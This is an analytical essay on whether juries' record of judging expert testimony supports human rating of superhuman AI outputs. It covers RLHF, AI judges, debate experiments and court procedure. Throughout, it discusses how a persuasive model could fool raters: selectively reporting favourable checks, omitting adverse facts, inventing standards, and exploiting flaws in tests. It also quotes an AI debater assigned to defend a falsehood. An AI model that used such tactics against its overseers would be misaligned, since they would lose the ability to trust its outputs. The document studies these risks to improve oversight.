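# Where the courtroom analogy fails for rating superhuman AI outputs

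## The comparison between trials and AI rating, and what it is meant to show

Companies train AI systems partly on human judgement. People called raters score or compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of output that scored well. This method can fail when the model knows more than the rater, who may then approve something wrong and have no way of noticing. One reply to this worry is an analogy with the courts. Juries decide cases that depend on expert testimony no juror could have produced, and societies let those decisions stand, so perhaps people can also rate the work of machines more capable than themselves.

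Jurors and people who rate AI outputs may both have to judge work they could not have done themselves. Suppose two structural engineers testify in a lawsuit over a collapsed bridge. The owner's engineer blames a bad weld that cracked over the years. The builder's engineer thinks the weld was sound and blames the owner for letting overweight trucks across. A juror who has never calculated a load has to decide whose account to accept. Similarly, a rater might read a long answer from an AI model about why the same bridge fell. The answer contains equations, refers to design standards and reaches a firm conclusion. The rater cannot follow the equations, but finds the answer clear and thorough, and approves it.

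### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the argument that moves from the juror to the rater has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practice premise: lay people judge experts in court.
2. Reliability premise: they do so well enough for others to rely on their verdicts.
3. Similarity premise: rating the outputs of a superhuman AI system is relevantly similar to judging experts in court.
4. Conclusion: people can rely on ratings of superhuman outputs.

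"Superhuman" need only mean better than the raters at the task. The practice premise is a fact. The reliability premise is disputed. Scholars disagree about how well jurors handle technical evidence, and accuracy is hard to measure because usually nobody knows the truth about a case independently of the verdict. We can grant the premise for the sake of argument, because if juries did badly there would be no precedent to borrow. The interesting question is whether a good record in court would give us any evidence about rating.

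Someone might accept the similarity premise mostly because checking is often easier than doing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out that a person who could not control a robot's joints can still see whether it landed a backflip. They also describe a harder class of task, in which the person cannot judge the result even after seeing it, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. The bridge belongs in that class, as does much of what experts tell juries. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains how a lay judge might handle even these tasks. A good enough judge can follow an argument without being able to invent it, and can test whether it is consistent and fits the facts that the judge can check. Irving and Askell thought only experiments could settle whether people are good enough judges, and the centuries-long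 record of the courts looks like such an experiment.

A difference between trials and AI rating damages the argument only if it affects whether approval tracks truth. It doesn't matter, for example, that jurors sit in a courtroom and raters work at home. Approval here means a favourable verdict or rating, whether or not the thing approved is correct, and it tracks truth to the extent that the judge approves correct claims more often than incorrect ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If a rater approves 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, 90% of the approved answers will be correct. If the same rater instead approves 85% of the wrong ones, only about 51% of the approved answers will be correct, which is hardly better than no rating at all. The rater approves the same share of correct answers in both cases, so the whole loss comes from false positives, which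 are approvals of wrong outputs.

A difference between trials and AI rating can also make ratings track truth better than verdicts do. For instance, a developer can slip questions with known answers into a rater's queue, which no court can do to a jury in the middle of a case.

The comparison also assumes that there is a truth to find. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes this assumption explicit by supposing that the outputs have a quality someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it straight away. The agenda also supposes that the model has more expertise than its raters and that their ratings are used to train it. Together, these conditions describe the situation considered here. They exclude matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, but include a question that Irving and Askell borrow from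 the courts, whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice. That question has a right answer, even though the person asked may know too little medicine and law to give it.

Jurors and raters both face what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, who knows more and may want something else. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, applied the idea to AI in a talk in February 2026. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) calls the oversight of capable models a particularly hard version of the problem, because the agents lack their principals' norms and incentives, the principals can monitor only a fraction of what the agents produce, and an agent that is more capable than its principal can learn to exploit the gap. Jurors face a milder version. An expert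 witness knows more than they do and is usually paid by one side, but the witness is also a person with a reputation to keep, and the jurors hear all the testimony. On this account, the rater is worse off in at least two ways. We need to look more closely at what courts and AI developers do to judge whether either difference affects how well verdicts and ratings track the truth, and by how much.

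### Two procedures, step by step

In an American civil jury case, one party files a claim and the other answers it. Before the trial, each side hands over documents and discloses what its experts intend to say. The judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and can exclude an expert whose methods look unsound. At the trial, each side calls its witnesses, and the opposing lawyer cross-examines them to bring out gaps and mistakes. The lawyers then sum up, and the judge instructs the jurors on the law and the standard of proof, which in most civil cases is whether a claim is more likely true than not. The jurors deliberate in private and return a verdict. The losing party may appeal, but appeal courts mostly look for legal errors and seldom hear the evidence again. Criminal trials demand stronger proof, and many countries would try the bridge case without a jury, but the two parties and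 the questioning of witnesses are common features.

The standard procedure for rating is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human ratings, or a model of those ratings, score highly. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, and a rater scores or compares them. A survey in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), run to check whether people share AI models' preference for certain biased answers, illustrates the rater's work. Twenty people from the crowdworking site Prolific handled 50 prompts each. For each prompt, they read a conversation between a user and an assistant and marked the best and worst of four candidate replies. These two choices determine which reply is preferred in five of the six possible pairs.

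The developer next uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts what raters would prefer. In the usual formulation it gives each output a number *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead for A means that raters are predicted to choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices. The formula has no term for correctness. If raters tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a reward model that fits their choices well will give the wrong answer the higher score.

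Finally, the developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The altered model produces new outputs, some of which may go back to raters for another round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers typically collect human labels offline, before the training that uses them, so the labels can end up describing an earlier version of the model. A trial has no counterpart to these last stages. The verdict settles the bridge case, and nobody uses it to train the engineers to be more convincing next time.

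### How much of the rating people still do

As of 2026, human raters supply only part of the training signal. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the output with a known answer or runs it against a set of tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as highly effective in both fields. The comparison with a jury does not apply there because a test suite cannot be persuaded, although a model may still exploit flaws in the tests.

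Elsewhere, models called AI judges now do much of the rating in place of people. They commonly use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to the particular prompt. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), research on post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model already trained on a huge body of text, is "migrating" from automatic checks in maths and code towards AI judges with rubrics in fields with no set answer to check against. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, lists the move beyond human-annotated data as one of three main directions in which RLHF has developed.

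*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on a family of models, divides tasks into two groups. Simple rules or test cases score the tasks whose answers are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which needs many human annotations, and had the model under training judge outputs against rubrics. It used reinforcement learning to train the model's judging as well as its answering, and reports needing only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The same network therefore writes the answers and grades them, roughly as if an expert witness also sat on the jury.

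Human ratings are still in use, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, mentions workers on data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Elasky and colleagues find that post-training in fields such as creative writing and the design of experiments still relies substantially on expert labels, AI ratings or both. Outsiders can only guess at the proportions, because the leading closed developers publish so little. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits some of the model's better behaviour to improved grading during reinforcement learning, but does not specify whether people or models do the grading. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, mentions data from vendors and experienced professionals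 but gives no figure for human ratings.

The argument from precedent applies to less of current training than it would have a few years ago. It still applies directly to the remaining human ratings, which are concentrated where outputs are hard to verify. It also applies indirectly to AI judges, because someone who, like the human raters, may know less than the model still has to write or approve the rubrics and decide whether to trust the judge's scores.

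### Debate and consultancy

One proposal for rating brings in the part of a trial that RLHF lacks, the opposing side. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing positions before a less capable judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compares the judge to a referee between two copies of a powerful model that nobody yet trusts. The idea comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, who set it out as a game in five steps:

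1. Both AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training teaches each to win.

Because human time is expensive, they expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most debates, much as a reward model stands in for human raters.

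The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and a judge can reach correct answers far beyond their own ability. They illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but if two champions play on from it to the end, the novice can count the score. They make a parallel argument from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations who checks single answers can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge presiding over a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length and that most theorists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this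 only as an analogy, and they think the claim about lying has to be established by experiment in each setting.

AI debate resembles a trial by design, although it draws at least as much on board games as on courts. Irving and colleagues call existing debates between people "a useful analogy" and single out legal argument, where specialists explain details to juries with no knowledge of the field. They add that knowing when legal arguments do and don't reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They also point out that a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas the AI debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither is assigned a falsehood to defend. Some later experiments did assign the sides, which brings debate closer to a trial. Voudouris proposes having a jury of several human judges oversee each debate, but warns that this helps only if their mistakes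 are largely independent. If the jurors share a bias, pooling their votes can make the error worse.

Consultancy is the same arrangement without the opponent. One AI system argues for one answer before a judge. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline to measure how much an opponent contributes. In the version Elasky and colleagues use, the consultant works out its own answer and then defends it. Other versions tell the consultant which answer to defend, even one it would otherwise reject.

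Ordinary rating resembles a trial less than either. The rater gets only the question and the answer, so the answer has to serve as both the evidence and the argument for it. Elasky and colleagues rank this procedure below full consultancy, in which the judge at least hears a defence. Showing the rater two or four outputs together does not turn the task into a debate, because the outputs typically come from the same model and none of them replies to another. Nobody designed ordinary rating to resemble a trial, so the record of juries can support it only through the features the two happen to share. Anyone who cites that record to defend ordinary rating has to believe that the bridge verdict would have been about as accurate if only one of the two engineers had testified.

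## One persuader or two: what an opponent adds

The bridge verdict might have been just as accurate with one engineer, depending on what the missing engineer would have told the jury. Suppose the owner kept a record of every truck that crossed. If the records show no overweight trucks, the owner's engineer will bring them to court. If they show hundreds, the engineer will talk about the weld instead, and the testimony may still be entirely true. A juror who has never heard of such records has no reason to ask for them, but the builder's lawyer does, and can demand them before the trial.

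### Facts that a party can hide but not invent

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, use an economic model to study when a decision-maker can rely on people who supply information out of self-interest. In the model, these people can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they present. A shrewd enough decision-maker may then need no opponent. For example, a truck owner whose records show no overweight trucks will produce those records. An owner with one overweight truck on record will produce them too, because a juror would infer something worse from silence. The same reasoning applies to an owner with two, and so on, until only the owner with the worst records has nothing to gain by speaking, so a juror who understands this can treat silence as an admission that the records are as bad as they could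 be.

To reason this way, the juror has to know that the records exist, what they would mean for the case and what the owner wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties does not generally protect a decision-maker who lacks this knowledge or sophistication. It does if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to reveal the facts that the other wants to hide. Two steel companies bidding to rebuild the bridge are competitors, but both want to hide from the owner that concrete would last longer.

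A persuasive AI model can break these assumptions. It can invent a clause in a design standard, and a rater without access to the standard can't verify it. The model may also have missed the fact that would refute its answer, so its silence isn't evidence that no such fact exists. Even if it states the decisive fact, the rater may not see what follows from it. A capable opponent could expose the invented clause or explain what the decisive fact implies, but it couldn't point out a flaw that neither system had detected.

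### A one-sided case before a perfect judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a one-sided case can lead even a perfectly rational judge to approve many falsehoods. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the judge and the prosecutor know this. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

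The prosecutor cannot lie, but does choose how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert. The law requires a full and honest report of the result, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If there were no investigation, she would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that implicates every guilty defendant and also three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, it gives these results:

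| | Test implicates | Test clears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an implicated defendant is guilty:

P(guilty | implicated) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when there is a tie, but a very slightly better test would remove the tie.) The judge therefore convicts 60 people, knowing that half are innocent, because she has no better option with this evidence. The investigation has raised the prosecutor's convictions from zero to 60, but the judge still reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

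A stricter standard of proof reduces the number of wrongful convictions the prosecutor can win. If a share *p* of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts at probability *t*, where *t* is higher than *p*, the prosecutor can win convictions in a share *p*/*t* of cases, and a share 1 − *t* of those convictions will be wrong. A judge who demanded 90% certainty would convict about 33 people, about three of them innocent. The example's threshold of one half is close to the standard in most civil cases, where a one-sided persuader can win many more wrong verdicts.

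Suppose a rater takes the judge's place and a model answers hard engineering questions, getting 30% of them right. The rater approves any answer that is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The model decides what to show alongside each answer, including which checks to run. For a bridge, it checks whether the forces in its analysis add up to the bridge's weight. Every correct analysis passes this check, and so do three-sevenths of the wrong ones. If the model reports the results honestly, the rater will approve 60 answers out of 100, and 30 of those will be wrong. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly. The rater approves the wrong answers because the model chose a check that many wrong answers can pass.

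Most real raters are in a weaker position than this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader can't distort or conceal a result, whereas a model could run five checks and mention only the one that came out well. The rater also seldom knows how the model chose its evidence, so the share of wrong approvals could rise above half. But a developer can choose the checks itself and require the model to run them, so that the persuader no longer designs the investigation.

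The prosecutor now faces a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals and can commission any test the prosecutor could. The prosecutor's test has implicated 60 people, 30 of them guilty. The defence commissions a test that conclusively identifies one of the guilty and reveals nothing about anyone else. The judge convicts that person, but only 29 of the other 59 are guilty, which is just under half, so she acquits them all. The prosecutor responds with a test that clears one innocent person. That leaves 29 guilty and 29 innocent, and the judge convicts all 58. Each lawyer keeps gaining by revealing one more fact, and neither can take back a fact once it is revealed. The exchange ends when the tests have sorted everyone correctly, with 30 convictions and 70 acquittals.

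In a formal version of this contest, the lawyers choose their investigations at the same time rather than in turn, but it is still true that an outcome is stable only if neither side would gain by revealing more. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the only stable outcome here is that the judge learns the full truth. For this to hold, each lawyer must be able to investigate whatever the other can, at no cost, and add to what the other has found. The judge must also draw the right conclusion from each new fact. Above all, the lawyers' interests must be opposed. If a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer, the original 60 convictions can stand, because neither prosecutor wants the judge to know more.

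### People choosing between opposed experts

Real people don't apply Bayes' rule so reliably, and real experts can lie. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested what opposition does under those conditions. Their 324 participants, all enrolled in undergraduate classes, answered maths questions from an American college entrance test. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each question, and they won 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, two participants saw the correct answer and then each recommended an answer to the rest. One of these "experts" earned money when the others answered correctly, and the other when they answered incorrectly. Everyone knew this, but only the experts knew who had which role.

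Boudreau and McCubbins write in their abstract that competition between experts let participants improve their decisions, but in their main comparison it tended not to raise performance above the control group's. The benefit came from cases where both experts told the truth. Participants seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. That assumption was usually correct because the expert who was paid for correct answers had no reason to back a wrong one.

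The results were better when the experts could argue. In some groups, each expert could give up to three reasons for a recommendation and respond to the other's reasons, and the participants then read a transcript. The hostile expert always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so the advice was always contradictory. These participants still made significantly better decisions than the control group.

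This is encouraging for debate between AI systems, but limited evidence about superhuman outputs. Given time, the participants could have solved many of the questions themselves, so a good reason may just have shown them how to check the answer. A rater who can't follow a structural calculation might get much less from two systems arguing about it.

### Courts with one strong side

Many court cases lack the two capable adversaries that defenders of the precedent credit courts with. The National Center for State Courts studied more than 900,000 American civil cases from 2012 and 2013 and found that both sides had lawyers in only 24% of them. Many were debt or eviction cases that never went before a jury. Still, a party without a lawyer may not know which facts matter legally, and may leave out a helpful one or volunteer a damaging one.

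Two sides with lawyers can be badly matched as well. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as one that bases its decision on the most favourable evidence from each side. A small example shows how unequal resources can distort the result in such a court. Suppose the collapse really caused $1 million of damage, and that honest experts' estimates fall evenly between zero and $2 million. Each party consults three experts and calls only the one whose estimate it likes best. On average, the claimant's witness will put the damage at $1.5 million and the defendant's will put it at $0.5 million. A jury that splits the difference gets the right figure, while one that heard and believed only the claimant's witness would be $500,000 too high. If the claimant can afford to consult nine experts, its best estimate rises to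 $1.8 million on average and the midpoint to $1.15 million. Hearing the opponent still removes most of the error, but the jury's figure is $150,000 too high on average, even though every witness was honest.

In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that adversarial procedure delivers a given level of justice more cheaply than an investigation run by the state. But it can produce large inequalities because each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigating, and they give this as one reason for sometimes preferring a state-run investigation. Opponents can also do harm by casting doubt. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to disclose. A cross-examiner then tries to persuade the court that the other side withheld something.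 Without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

### Courts that hear one side

In an ex parte proceeding, the decision-maker hears only one side, usually because there is no time to bring in the other or because a warning would defeat the purpose, as with a search warrant. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works mainly this way. Federal officials apply to it in secret for permission to monitor suspected spies and terrorists, and the target doesn't take part. The court rejected only 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012.

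A high approval rate does not prove that the court approved applications it should have refused. The government may bring only strong cases, and its lawyers can revise or withdraw an application when the court raises doubts. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that about 24% of the matters submitted over three months involved substantive changes before the final decision.

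The Justice Department's Inspector General later produced more direct evidence by comparing applications with the FBI's own files. A December 2019 report on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, listed 17 significant errors and omissions in one application and three renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had previously given another US agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, which would have made some of the conduct the FBI presented as suspicious look more innocent. A different judge had approved each of the four applications, and the department later conceded that at least the last two had lacked sufficient grounds.

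The Inspector General then reviewed 29 other applications and reported the first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the supporting file for four. All of the other 25 contained apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, about 20 per application on average. The Justice Department judged only a handful of the errors material and said that none invalidated an approval. We therefore can't tell from the reviews how often the court decided wrongly, but they show that mistakes got past experienced judges when nobody taking part had a reason to look for them.

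Where only one side appears before the court, American law tries to make up for the missing opponent by requiring more of the side that is present. In an ordinary trial, a lawyer may not lie to the court but need not volunteer facts that hurt the client, since the opposing lawyer can bring those out. In these one-sided (ex parte) proceedings, the American Bar Association's model rules require the lawyer to disclose every known material fact that the court needs for an informed decision, including unfavourable facts. The surveillance court also expected this candour from the government, and the FBI required its agents to keep a document supporting each factual statement. Neither safeguard prevented the omissions in the Page applications. A duty of candour works only if the persuader knows the adverse facts, recognises that they matter and chooses to disclose them.

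Congress had already created a partial substitute for an opponent in 2015, when it required the court to maintain a panel of outside advisers and usually to appoint one when an application raised a new or significant question of law. Routine applications, which depend mainly on facts, seldom qualify, and no adviser took part in the Page case. After the 2019 report, the court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, to assess the FBI's plans for reform. He told the court they were inadequate and proposed further changes. An adviser like this can find weaknesses the government would not point out, but doesn't represent the target and may not know the target's side.

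Grand juries come closer to AI rating because their members are lay people. They decide whether a prosecutor has enough evidence to bring a serious charge, and they normally hear only the prosecutor's case. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Williams* (1992) that federal prosecutors have no enforceable duty to show a grand jury evidence that favours the suspect. Federal figures for 2010 record 11 refusals to indict, against roughly 162,000 prosecutions. The low standard of proof and prosecutors' habit of bringing cases they expect to win explain part of this. Grand juries are a legal precedent for lay people judging a one-sided expert case, but their approval does not establish guilt, and the defendant can still contest the charge at trial with a lawyer.

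### Two answers from the same model

Raters often compare two or more outputs, so they may seem to hear more than one persuader. Comparing answers gives them information that a single answer can't. If one answer blames the weld and the other blames the trucks, the rater learns that the question is open and that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete.

Competition for the rater's preference might also encourage more openness. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who each reveal information about the quality of their own proposal to someone choosing among them. Each rival reveals more as the number of competitors grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. This happens even though no rival comments on another's proposal, so the setup is closer to comparing answers than to a trial. But each rival wants its own proposal to win,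 whereas training has pushed both of an AI model's answers towards the same kind of approval. If that training has taught the AI model to leave out awkward facts, both answers may leave out the same ones.

Agreement is also weaker evidence in a comparison than it was in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment. Participants there could trust two matching recommendations because one of the experts earned money only when the participants answered correctly, and so would seldom join the other in a lie. Two answers from one model may match because the model made the same mistake twice. Suppose two sources each answer a two-option question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. If the second source always repeats the first, the figure stays at 70%.

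A comparison also produces a winner when both answers are wrong. If the model that is right 30% of the time makes independent errors on two attempts, both answers will be wrong in 49% of pairs, both will be right in 9%, and only 42% will give the rater a correct answer to prefer to an incorrect one. Shared errors would make pairs of wrong answers more common. The usual reward model learns only from the difference between two scores, so it can't learn from a comparison alone that neither answer deserved approval. In court, by contrast, a claimant who fails to prove the case loses, even if the defendant's explanation is no better. Developers can get some of this protection by letting raters reject both answers, if the rejections count in training.

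A comparison mainly lacks rebuttal. The answer that blames the trucks does not explain why the weld theory fails, so the rater has to find the point of disagreement, work out which facts would settle it and look for them. In court, most of that work falls to people who know the subject and have a reason to do it. Using outputs from rival companies' models would make the contest more genuine, but the rater would still have to work out what each answer gets wrong.

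### When the judge asks the questions

Much of continental Europe gives the judge a larger role. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an inquisitorial system as one in which the judge investigates the facts and directs the collection of evidence. In an adversarial system, the parties do most of this while the judge stays neutral and comparatively passive. Real legal systems mix the two. If courts can reach sound decisions with the judge in charge of the inquiry, perhaps a rater who checks sources and asks questions could also do without an opponent.

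The economist Gordon Tullock thought that judge-led courts would be more accurate than adversarial ones, because in an adversarial trial one side gains by obscuring the truth. Zywicki describes his example in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. If each party supplies 45% of the resources in an American case and the government supplies 10%, then 55% goes towards the right result and 45% towards the wrong one. If the government instead supplies 90% and each party 5%, then 95% goes towards the right result. Tullock assumed these percentages rather than measuring them.

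Zywicki objects that somebody has to discover the truth before anyone can obscure it. A judge in charge of an investigation has to do the searching but suffers little from a mistake, and so may stop too soon. In experiments Zywicki reviews, investigators in the judge's role tended to stop once they thought they had enough evidence, while lawyers with weak cases worked harder. But the extra evidence is useful only if it could change the result, and some of the extra effort goes into confusing the court. Zywicki agrees with Tullock that adversarial procedure costs more, and thinks its defenders have not clearly shown that it is accurate enough to justify the expense.

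Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds adversarial procedure strictly better than inquisitorial, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Kobayashi and Froeb weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an idealised judge and find that neither system is always better. Much depends on whether people can falsify evidence and how much it costs them. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let parties misrepresent the evidence at a cost and find that the two sides never both testify. If the evidence strongly favours one party, only that party testifies, and if it is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither does.

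Whether opposed parties or a questioning judge is better at bringing out a hidden fact seems to depend on what each side knows about the other's secrets. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared the two procedures in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, which Zywicki cites. Opposed parties did better when the uninformed side had some idea of what the other was hiding, and the judge did better when that side had no idea. This makes sense, because a lawyer who doesn't know what to look for may avoid a question that could produce a damaging answer, while a neutral judge can ask an open question without caring which side the answer helps.

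The same distinction applies to AI outputs. If an analysis of the bridge uses the wrong formula, a second model with similar knowledge has a good chance of noticing and a reason to object. If the first model guessed the weight of the trucks and presented the guess as a measurement, the second may have no evidence that it was a guess. A rater could ask where the number came from, although the model might not answer truthfully. Raters who can question a model, run its code or consult outside sources have some of an investigating judge's powers. But they usually lack the judge's training, and they don't hear from an opposing party, as even Tullock's inquisitorial court would. A rater who can only read and score a finished answer can't ask about the truck weights and has no opponent to challenge them.

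## Experiments that give AI outputs an opponent

Researchers have tried supplying the missing opponent. In a typical experiment, two AI systems argue over a question to which the experimenters know the answer, and a judge who doesn't know it picks a side. If judges do much better after hearing two systems than after hearing one, a developer could make rating more like a trial by adding a second system, and juries' track record would become more relevant. An opponent often helps, but the gains are uneven, and people who hear both sides still make many mistakes. Some of the best results come from judges who can check what the opponent tells them. These experiments use existing models that follow written instructions, and training the debaters on the judge's verdicts could change the results.

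### Debaters with information the judge lacks

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was an early success. Two models debated questions about a text that they could read and the judge could not. Both human and AI judges reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer. Verdicts were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

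The debaters in this experiment resemble lawyers who have both seen the truck records. If one misdescribes a page, the other can quote it. But the bridge rater could have the whole file and still not follow the analysis. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from reasoning better about it.

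*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic, where a weaker AI judge sees everything the debaters see. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### People who hear both sides

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people without giving the debaters any secret text. They analysed 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with AI systems, and then chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants began with a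 mistaken general belief about the subject.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The copy defending the false statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The other copy pointed to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976.

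Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who had a consultancy, which presents only one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This group did not improve even though they could question the consultant between rounds, which many raters can't do. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

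A significant gain in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that debate is better than consultancy, because the difference between the groups might itself be due to chance. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference for human judges, but their published figures are detailed enough to run one. The result depends on what we compare. After the exchange, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance more than one time in five. Comparing how much each group changed gives stronger evidence for debate, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but it would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room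 to improve.

The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of the right answer. In the same figures, only 4 of the 38 people who began with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, against 18 of 41 after a consultancy. The opponent didn't make corrections more common. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected it after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy.

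The consultancy result, though, is weak evidence of how many errors a rater would approve in practice. The researchers had the consultant defend the true statement in some runs and the false one in others, so a judge who believed every consultant would have been right about half the time. If a model chose its own answers and got 90% of them right, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. The result does suggest that a consultant arguing for a falsehood can be about as convincing as one arguing for the truth, and when that happens, a rating carries no information.

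Even with an opponent, participants scored only 57.6%. They did better than they had on their own, but the sample is too small to rule out that people who read these debates would do no better than chance. Participants who started with the mistaken general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong at the end. A separate group of 89 read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

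The questions were also easier in one respect than those a superhuman model would raise. Participants lacked facts, but they could see why Concorde mattered once somebody mentioned it, whereas the bridge rater might not see why a fact matters even after hearing it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions involve no long chains of reasoning, and no subject experts checked the statements.

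### Adding a jury

A jury has several members who discuss the case, so Carro and colleagues also tested groups. In one condition, two to four people read a debate and then talked it over online for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. In another, one person deliberated with two AI judges who had taken opposite sides. The researchers also took people who had read the same debate and already answered individually, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted each group's votes, either equally or weighted by each person's confidence.

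| Human judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | no discussion |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | no discussion |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | no discussion |
| Individuals in a human group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Person with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

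Both kinds of voting produced significant gains, and the weighted vote had the highest final accuracy. Discussion produced no measurable gain. In the human groups, accuracy stayed almost the same while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This is only weak evidence against the view that deliberation is what makes juries reliable, because the groups chatted online for ten minutes, while juries can talk in person for hours. The finding is more useful to developers, because collecting independent votes costs much less than convening a jury for every output.

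Weighting votes by confidence worked because confident people were more often right. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were correct about 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments met that threshold. A developer could keep only the confident ratings, but would lose most of the data.

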